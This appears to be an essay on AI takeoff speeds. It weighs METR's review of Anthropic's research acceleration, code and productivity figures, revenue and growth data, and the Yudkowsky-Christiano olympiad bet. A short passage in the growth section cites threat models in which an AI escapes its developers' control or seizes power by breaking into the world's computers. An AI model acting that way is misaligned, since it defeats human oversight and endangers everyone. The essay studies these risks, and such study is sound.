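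At 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lead amounts to about 4.7 points. But if progress became ten times faster once a company's AI reached a certain level, and one company got there four months before the next, the leader would gain about 47 points in those four months, as much as in 40 months at the old pace. That is more than the 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Even a seven-week lead would amount to about 16 months of progress at the old pace.

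The obvious objection is that followers would speed up too. How much this helps them depends on when they speed up and by how much:

| What the follower does | Gap at the start | Gap after 4 months | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speeds up | 4.7 points | 47 points | 131 points |
| Speeds up fivefold at the same time as the leader | 4.7 points | 28 points | 75 points |
| Speeds up tenfold, four months after the leader | 4.7 points | 47 points | 47 points |
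| Speeds up tenfold at the same time as the leader | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |

A follower that speeds up tenfold four months after the leader does stays four months behind, but the leader now makes ten times as much progress in that time. If both companies speed up together, perhaps because the leader sells its best AI to everyone, the follower can reach the leader's current level in 12 days.

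Leads were short from 2024 to 2026, which shows that competitors catch up quickly when people do most of the research and everyone is moving at roughly today's speed. But a company could have an ordinary lead until it started to benefit much more from its own AI, so the short leads don't show which of these cases is realistic.

A little evidence suggests that followers can keep up when progress speeds up. ECI progress almost doubled in speed around 2024, while the average open-weight lag grew only from three months to four. Open developers must therefore have sped up nearly as much as the leaders. The comparison is rough, because the earlier average covers months before and after the change. The speed-up also came largely from reasoning models, a method that others could copy. Followers would find it harder to match a speed-up that came from a company's unreleased AI.

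*My picture of the present in AI* suggests that AI is now speeding up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. These are one person's judgments, and faster engineering doesn't translate directly into faster progress. But if the ranking is right, the fivefold case above may be a better guide than either tenfold case.

Copying would also become less effective, because ideas spread through papers and job changes, which would still take human amounts of time. If an idea takes six months to reach a rival, the rival is six months behind today. If research moved ten times faster, the same delay would leave it behind by five years of progress at today's pace. The rival could use its own AI to rediscover the idea, which is easier once it knows that a solution exists, but the leader would have the better AI for finding the next one.

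A limited supply of chips could hold the leader back. Hanson admitted in 2011 that a first mover might gain a dangerous advantage if brain emulation started working when computing was already cheap, because it could immediately run a great many copies. He thought computing would probably still be expensive then. Computing is expensive for AI companies now, so a leader with better software but fewer chips than its rivals might not get the full tenfold speed-up.

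If progress kept accelerating instead of settling at a higher speed, a constant delay would mean a growing gap in capability. In the earlier example of a software intelligence explosion with r = 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. After four months the leader has completed about five doublings, so its software is 32 times as efficient as that of a follower just starting the same process. Four months later the follower has completed its own five doublings and is still four months behind, but the leader has completed about 18, and its software is roughly 8,000 times as efficient as the follower's.

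## How much AI is speeding up AI research

A leader's advantage would grow in this way only if its AI made its research much faster. Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge this speedup mainly from figures the laboratories published about themselves. Most of those figures measure the amount of work done, such as lines of code written, rather than how much better the next model became.

### Counting code and tasks

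In spring 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as before coding agents. Anthropic said the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

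One reason is that people now write things they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 (Shibu 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). According to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*, 27% of the work they did with Claude's help was tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Some of those tasks may have been valuable, but the engineers were presumably already doing the most valuable ones.

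Anthropic's more striking examples have the same problem. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic is unlikely to have paid someone to spend four years on this work, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's usual work. People also have to review the code Claude writes, and The Decoder reports that this has become a bottleneck at the company.

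Two of Anthropic's tests come closer to research. In one, Claude has to make a piece of training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster a year later. An experienced person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The task suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the result.

In the other test, Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a poor detour. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 six months earlier. This is evidence that the models improved, but it can't show that Claude has better judgment than people, because Anthropic left out the moments when the person had chosen well.

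In September 2026 Anthropic also began publishing how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously, so people were still supervising the work it led. The 26% may also overstate Claude's share of the progress, since people may keep the hardest and most important tasks for themselves.

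### What eight times as much code is worth

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to calculate how much research the additional code represents. His simplest model is:

research output = √(code × other work)

Research output can be modeled as the square root of the product of code output and other work, which includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. This gives the two equal weight, on the assumption that researchers used to spend about half their time coding. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

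Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed and researchers work 2.8 times as fast, research as a whole speeds up only about 1.8 times.

The answer also depends on whether a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line of human code:

| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Speedup per researcher | Speedup of research overall |
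|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function | 4.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code is nearly worthless | 2.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |

The 1.83 comes from ten developers whose AI-assisted and unassisted code METR could compare, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57. The last row follows an objection about wordiness from Kwa's colleague Nate Rush. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase in code per person, which went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by spring 2026. He saw little sign that the newer models were much wordier than earlier ones.

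Kwa also tried models in which extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work, and the estimate stayed close to 2.8. That estimate holds only if researchers spend their time where it helps research most. He admits they may not, partly because writing code with AI has become more fun. His best guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

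### Feeling faster

Laboratories also ask their staff how much AI helps, but people are poor judges of this. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on bugs and features in their own projects. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks, yet they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown does not show how the much better models of late 2026 affect productivity, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason for caution about self-reported gains. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. If they overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about 2.8. Their error could be smaller, because they have more practice with AI, or larger, because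 they want their product to succeed.

METR (2026) later asked technical workers about both speed and value. The median worker reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both can be true if AI mostly speeds up less valuable tasks. The same people estimated that AI had them producing 1.3 times as much value in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times as much in March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers roughly the period of the trial, when AI was slowing some developers down. The survey covered different people and tasks than the trial, but METR, too, had reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as people reported.

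In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticized the company for relying on a staff survey. METR said that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the report considered only full automation of research, though AI could speed up research substantially before that point.

The highest figures come from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. In October 2026, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers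 and one person's speed is different from the company's.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Better evidence requires comparing the models' progress with everything that might have caused it. METR had the chance to do this when it examined Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the examination from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and that METR published its findings on November 5.

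METR saw test scores for unreleased models, past estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances. According to the list that Mowshowitz reproduces, it also saw Anthropic's spending over time on running AI agents, and interviewed about fifteen staff. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

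METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this.

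Readers can't check most of the published report, which is its main weakness. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where its conclusions depended on such evidence but couldn't show the evidence itself. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but he still thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

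### A line about twice as steep

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. The part of the evidence that readers can see is mainly the trend on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

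| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's judgment from all its evidence | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

In the main analysis of *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's models gained as much in a year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025.

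The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is wider because METR also varied its assumptions, including how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Replacing the S-shaped curve behind the index with another can stretch the top of the scale, making recent gains look larger, or compress it, making them look smaller. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, but few gave results near the extremes. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every version still showed progress at around twice the earlier pace.

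METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's early models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the earlier trend line too low and the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did, which would make its scores harder to compare with theirs. The first explanation would lower the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, while the second is a reason to trust the comparison with Anthropic's own past. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced by it.

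Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but for a different reason. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which may have produced a jump that won't recur every year. At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings as much progress as 1.9 years did before. If the jump accounts for half a year of that progress, the lasting rate is 1.4 times the old pace.

If Mythos had been a single jump, later models should have returned to the old rate of progress. The public ones largely did, but METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the rate look more likely. The estimate of a lasting change therefore depends heavily on a few models that nobody outside Anthropic can test.

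### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On this estimate, if the overall pace was 1.9 times its earlier level, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that level, because 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. The same share would give about 1.2 times if the overall figure were only 1.3, and 2.6 times if it were 3.

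The 12-fold gains in the Slack polls don't fit this well. By the formula Kwa cites, researchers who worked 12 times as fast would raise the overall pace of research almost fourfold. Research would move at 1.7 times the usual pace if researchers were about 2.7 times as productive. That is near Kwa's estimate for the spring, although his figure covers only help with coding.

METR reached its 80% partly by ruling out other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but steady growth had already contributed to the old trend, so compute could explain the steeper trend only if it had started growing faster. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that these can't explain why it has lasted.

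Rodriguez also finds support in the timing, because the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to program for hours without help. This support is weaker than it seems, because METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration at that point. For Rodriguez's argument to hold, AI's share would have to have grown over the following year as those other causes faded.

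The interviews are consistent with such a change but can't show how large it was. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor in the speedup. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. The 80% is therefore an informed guess by people who saw the redacted evidence.

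### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the danger from automated research "low", but was less confident than before because its best tests had become too easy, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

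Anthropic was less sure about the factor of 2 in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

KSL reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

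In September Anthropic still said that it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI. Two months later METR found that the pace had roughly doubled from all causes. The two findings may be consistent, because METR's figures imply that AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.7 times its earlier level. But METR's range for the total goes up to 3 times, so AI alone could also have doubled the pace.

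Anthropic has since changed its position. According to Rodriguez, the company says in its latest filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis.

### Assistance and autonomous research

Almost all of this acceleration comes from AI helping people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life", early examples that suggested it might soon. Anthropic staff still thought people were better at seeing the bigger picture, and the company considers the main remaining gap to be choosing the right problems and noticing dead ends early.

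The difference between helping and working alone matters because the human part of the work limits the total speedup. If AI does a share a of the work and does it s times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

If people still do 20% of the work at their old speed, research can go at most 5 times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. If people do 5%, the limit is 20 times, and if they do none, only other constraints, such as chips, limit the speed. So a steady fall in the human share can produce a sharp rise in speed as that share nears zero, which gives Yudkowsky a reason to expect an abrupt change. But a laboratory would pass through the fivefold and twentyfold stages first, as Christiano expects.

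Yudkowsky suggested that AI could be mediocre at improving AI for a month, or an hour. At Anthropic, this stage has lasted about a year counting from the start of the acceleration, and longer counting from the first useful coding agents. Yudkowsky could reply that the relevant period starts only when AI can sustain a chain of improvements without people.

METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration within the next twelve months and found no strong evidence of any in algorithms, data, or chips for training and experiments. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks. The finding also doesn't refute the argument that the need for chips to run experiments could limit the acceleration, because a shortage that hardly matters when researchers are two or three times as productive could matter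 a great deal if AI supplied a thousand times as much labor.

OpenAI's records of its own research tasks give less reason to expect autonomous research soon. Naam reads them as flat over the first seven months of 2026. The 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes over the whole period, and July's results were similar.

Models may have improved somewhat even if their success rate in these records is flat, because researchers may give a better model harder tasks, including harder ones of the same length. The records are still closer to researchers' actual work than a benchmark is, and they show how often someone has to intervene. They also don't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because a model that needs frequent corrections can still save its users a lot of time.

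## Economic growth before a takeoff

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but world economic growth has not sped up similarly. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027. At 3.1% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

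In Christiano's version of a gradual takeoff, output doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year on average, before the first year in which it doubles. On the IMF's figures, output in 2027 will be about 10% higher than in 2024, so it would have to grow another 81% in 2028 to complete a four-year doubling.

These growth figures don't yet refute either side. Christiano predicted which of two events would come first, and neither has happened. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until a sudden end. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, would also predict figures like these.

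However, Christiano's recent forecasts make his test harder to pass. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. If that happened and output doubled the year after, his 2018 prediction would fail, because there would be no time for a four-year doubling first. The prediction could still come true if even a superintelligence needed several years to build factories and robots. For example, successive annual growth rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would multiply output by 2.4 over four years. The result of the test would then depend more on the speed of construction than on how smoothly AI had improved.

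### What AI investment adds to output

World output is a noisy measure of AI's effects because many other things affect it. In 2026 a war in the Middle East kept oil above $100 a barrel. The IMF thought global growth would have fallen to 2.5% if governments and companies hadn't drawn down reserves, found other suppliers and used less oil. Its managing director called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping growth near 3%, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026).

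That investment is a poor measure of how useful AI is. Building a data center adds to output even if its chips never do any valuable work. Much of the gain goes to other countries. If an American company spends $100 million on servers and imports $70 million worth of them, US output rises by only $30 million. The IMF expected imports to offset AI's boost to the US economy, and forecast US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. It raised its forecasts for countries that supply AI hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

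This trade fits Hanson's argument that a leading project has to share its gains with its suppliers. But the gains don't reach many countries. By the IMF's count, 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth in October, down from 54 in April, though the war probably explains part of the change.

Christiano would also expect heavy investment in the years before a takeoff, but a bubble would look much the same. The IMF listed a loss of confidence in AI's profitability among the main risks to growth. On the day it published the forecast, South Korea's main share index fell 5.5% as investors sold AI stocks, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

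According to the Korea Times, the IMF's forecast for 2027 assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. That assumption rules out an AI-driven acceleration, so the forecast is no evidence against a takeoff that year.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what signs might appear in the economy before information technology came to dominate growth and output accelerated.

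Much depends on whether people spend a larger share of their money on information technology as it gets cheaper. Suppose the output of information technology grows 20% a year and everything else grows 2%. The growth of the whole economy is roughly the average of the two, weighted by how much people spend on each:

| Information technology's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
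| 1% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 94% | 19% |

If cheap computing easily replaces other things, its share rises and growth accelerates down the table. If people mostly want computing alongside food, housing and medical care, its share shrinks as its price falls, and the slow industries determine growth. Whitfill and Wu studied the same question of substitution, but for chips and researchers rather than the whole economy.

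Nordhaus found little sign that spending was shifting toward the goods whose prices fell fastest. He also looked for faster growth in productivity and wages, and for rising capital per unit of output, but found no such acceleration. Two trends did point toward a singularity, as owners of capital were receiving a rising share of income and information technology made up a rising share of the capital stock. But both were changing so slowly that, on his extrapolations, a singularity was on the order of a century away.

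The share of information technology in the capital stock is the sign most likely to have changed since. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Customers also spend far more on AI than they did a year ago, even though the cost of running a model of given ability has fallen quickly, which is the pattern a singularity would require. But they are also buying better models, so lower prices don't fully explain the increase, and spending on a product can grow this way while it is new even if the product never dominates the economy.

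Productivity gives less support. Output grows when people work more hours or produce more per hour, so with US output growing at 2.3%, productivity can't be growing much faster unless Americans are working substantially fewer hours.

### Why growth could explode

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the theoretical case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They asked whether AI that could replace most human labor would make the economy grow by around 30% a year, about ten times as fast as it does now. At that rate, output would double every two years and eight months.

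They mainly argue that an economy can't currently use its profits to make more workers. It can buy more machines, but each extra machine adds less without more people to run them. If computers could do people's jobs, companies could buy labor as they buy machines. Suppose a computer that replaces one worker costs $40,000 and earns $40,000 a year after running costs. An owner who reinvests all the earnings doubles this workforce every year. Earnings would fall as such workers became plentiful, unless factories, energy and new ideas kept up, but AI workers could help supply those too.

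Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the possibility that automation would be slow. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody could yet be confident of it.

If people want goods in fixed proportions, economic growth depends heavily on the pace of automation. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of all work at no cost, and the people who did that work move to the remaining jobs. Output can then rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − a), the same limit that human work sets on the speed of research. Automating half of all work doubles output once, so a four-year doubling would require AI to take over half the world's work in four years, apart from any contribution from ordinary growth. Ten years of 30% growth would raise output almost 14-fold, which would require automating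 about 93% of all work.

Current AI is far from this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), Dwarkesh Patel says that models are still worse than people at almost everything, that information technology is only about 1% of the economy, and that well-defined programming tasks are a small part of that. If AI made all of that 1% free, the formula gives a rise in output of about 1%, so even extraordinary progress in programming can barely raise world output. The true gain could be larger, because the formula ignores new products that cheap software might make possible.

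Erdil himself doesn't expect the conditions for explosive growth soon. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's median date for full automation at 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

### Whether growth would come in time to be a warning

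In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues against relying on world output because AI could bring about a point of no return before it has much effect on the economy. After that point, people who want to reduce the risk from AI can no longer do much about it. This might happen if an AI escapes its developers' control or one group gains a decisive advantage. Growth could then accelerate too late to serve as a warning, or never accelerate.

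Political power doesn't always follow economic growth. Kokotajlo has written elsewhere about Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with small Spanish forces and many local allies. Nobody could have predicted these conquests from a chart of world output. The same would be true if an AI gained power by breaking into most of the world's computers, since the break-ins wouldn't add to output.

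One reply follows from Christiano's argument about the profits from weaker AI. If the predecessors of a dangerous AI were good enough to transform the economy, growth should rise before the point of no return. Economic output also has an advantage over benchmarks, because a company can train a model to do well on a test but can't easily train it to raise a whole country's income.

This reply is weaker if the predecessors mainly do AI research. A model that speeds up its developer's work brings in no revenue until the developer sells the result. There may also be too little time for much economic growth before a takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the speedup METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A factory takes longer than that to build, so most of the economic effects would have to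 come after superintelligence.

Revenue from AI should respond sooner than world output. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI laboratories take in much less. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) took this gap as evidence that the models lack important abilities, though some people attribute it to companies' slow adoption of new technology. He thought an AI as capable as a human employee would spread very quickly, because it could read a company's files within minutes and employers could copy one that worked well. He also pointed out that laboratories still train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system that learned on the job as people do wouldn't need this training.

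Patel may underestimate the delays, since even an excellent new employee can't start treating patients without a license. But his argument is a useful check on claims that current models already match human workers.

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, despite AI's low revenue today. He thinks models may become good at AI research while they are still poor at most other jobs, because computers can check many of the results. They could then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems would be good at a much wider range of work. If he is right, AI's revenue could remain small compared with the world's wages until shortly before a takeoff. Low revenue would therefore be poor evidence about how soon much better models might arrive, even if it is good evidence about today's models.

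Some of the disagreement about AI's future comes from the choice of measure. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. A critic had answered an earlier article of his by citing the rapid growth of capability measures such as METR's time horizon and ECI.

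### Revenue and adoption at Anthropic

In late 2026 the market indicators and the capability measures seemed to move in opposite directions. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show its revenue growth slowing during the same months in which METR found faster progress. The second and third rows below come from the amended filing, and the first is what remains of the nine-month total of $33.24 billion:

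| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Increase in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets larger, but here the increase in dollars fell too. Growth in the third quarter was also slow compared with the previous year. According to the forum post *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, Anthropic's revenue grew about 800% in 2025, equivalent to about 73% a quarter.

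Growth of 47% a quarter is still extraordinary, since it would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, annualized, is about 0.06% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. If growth continued at that pace, revenue would reach a tenth of today's world output in a little over three years. Nothing suggests it will continue for so long, but the calculation shows how an industry could go from economically negligible to enormous within one four-year interval.

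Anthropic's base of large customers has grown quickly. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, compared with about 950 a year earlier. About 250 brought in at least $10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spent around nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same year. If the two figures cover the same customers, roughly 70% of the money came from organizations that were already paying Anthropic a year earlier. Much of the growth would then have come from existing customers spending more, which is weaker evidence of how far AI has spread through the rest of the economy.

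### Why revenue might slow while progress speeds up

In his November interview with Christiano, Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if METR had found that progress had doubled. The slowdown hasn't persuaded Christiano that METR is wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a commentary on the interview, quotes him as saying that the data fit a rough doubling of the pace over the past 6 to 12 months, even with diminishing returns and limited computing power already slowing progress.

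The two findings may be compatible because Anthropic's customers can't buy its best models. METR's case for a lasting acceleration depended heavily on unreleased models, while revenue comes from public ones, so there was little reason to expect revenue growth to accelerate. This fits the evidence well but doesn't explain why revenue growth slowed instead of staying the same.

A shortage of chips could explain the slowdown. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times as high as a year earlier, while revenue was 13 times as high. Revenue can't outgrow computing by that much forever. Revenue is now growing 47% a quarter, or about 4.6-fold a year, which is close to the growth in spending on computing. In *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026), Digitec also expects the computing power Anthropic has bought to limit its growth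 at some point.

But a company with more customers than it can serve should be able to raise its prices. Anthropic instead went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, as Nolan (2026) also describes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Digitec suspects that temporary discounts on computing power from SpaceX had expired. If so, the loss isn't good evidence of weak demand, but one wouldn't expect it from a shortage alone either.

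Some customers may have moved to a competitor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra near the end of the quarter, and other companies had released strong models over the summer. Customers who switch reduce Anthropic's growth but not the industry's, so one company's sales are a poor guide to whether demand for AI as a whole is slowing. One company's models are also a poor guide to whether the whole industry is speeding up.

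The skeptical explanation is that progress has sped up mainly on tasks that matter less to customers. METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks. Naam estimated in November that the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own research tasks, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. If the gap keeps widening, benchmark scores could rise twice as fast without the models becoming twice as valuable.

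Naam's figures come from research work, which may be harder for AI than what most customers need. They also can't explain why revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, when the same weakness was already present. Customers may have rushed to adopt coding agents in the spring because the agents had just become good enough, and growth may then have slowed once the most eager companies had them. If so, revenue would jump whenever models crossed a threshold of usefulness, and a single slow quarter would be weak evidence of the underlying rate of progress.

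Anthropic's unreleased models should help distinguish these explanations once they go on sale. If customers were waiting for better models, revenue growth should then recover, provided Anthropic has enough chips to run them. If the new models score much higher on benchmarks but growth keeps slowing across the industry despite spare computing power, Naam's explanation will look much stronger.

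## Bets, forecasts and claims of vindication

Arguments over revenue and benchmarks are hard to settle because few people said beforehand which result would prove them wrong. Yudkowsky and Christiano did so once, in their bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high school students, with three problems and four and a half hours on each of two days. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano, who had competed in the IMO himself, at first thought this was totally out of reach. Then he looked up old problems and medal thresholds, and within a week raised his estimate to 8%. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his rules would usually be the sixth.

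The two estimates differ because an AI can sometimes win gold by solving problems that are hard for people but fairly mechanical for a computer. Christiano thought a conventional theorem-proving program might solve geometry, some inequalities and the easiest problem of each day, which would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

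Christiano wrote a note on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, explaining how he would judge the result. The system had to exist before the 2025 contest and keep to the students' time limits. It could draft many proofs but had to submit one, and a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the one that worked. There was no partial credit. Christiano also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Shortly before the result, the market probability of a gold medal was 45%.

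In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general-purpose language model had solved the first five problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. IMO graders marked the proofs from Google's model, while OpenAI asked three former medalists to mark its model's. Yudkowsky had won by Christiano's terms, but neither model solved the sixth problem, in combinatorics, so Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem held up that year.

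The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results when companies choose the test conditions. A team that works on a problem together and submits only its best answer can do far better than its members would alone. Official grading confirmed that Google's proofs were correct, but outsiders still depend on the companies for much of what they know about how the models produced their proofs.

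Christiano and Yudkowsky started from an existing challenge when setting the terms of their bet. That challenge required the AI to be open source before the contest. Yudkowsky objected at the time that this requirement could hide a real technical success, and Christiano's later terms dropped it. Both winning models were unreleased, so neither would have counted under the original rule.

### What one bit is worth

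To score the bet, one compares the probabilities the two men gave to what happened:

| Result | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Ratio | Someone who trusted both equally now gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 16% | 8% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky 67% |
| AI doesn't win gold | 84% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | Christiano 52% |

A ratio of two to one is one bit of evidence, which raises a probability of one half to two thirds. Had there been no gold medal, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, so he would need to win about eight such bets to make up for losing one. This is fair, because he gave the unlikely event the lower probability.

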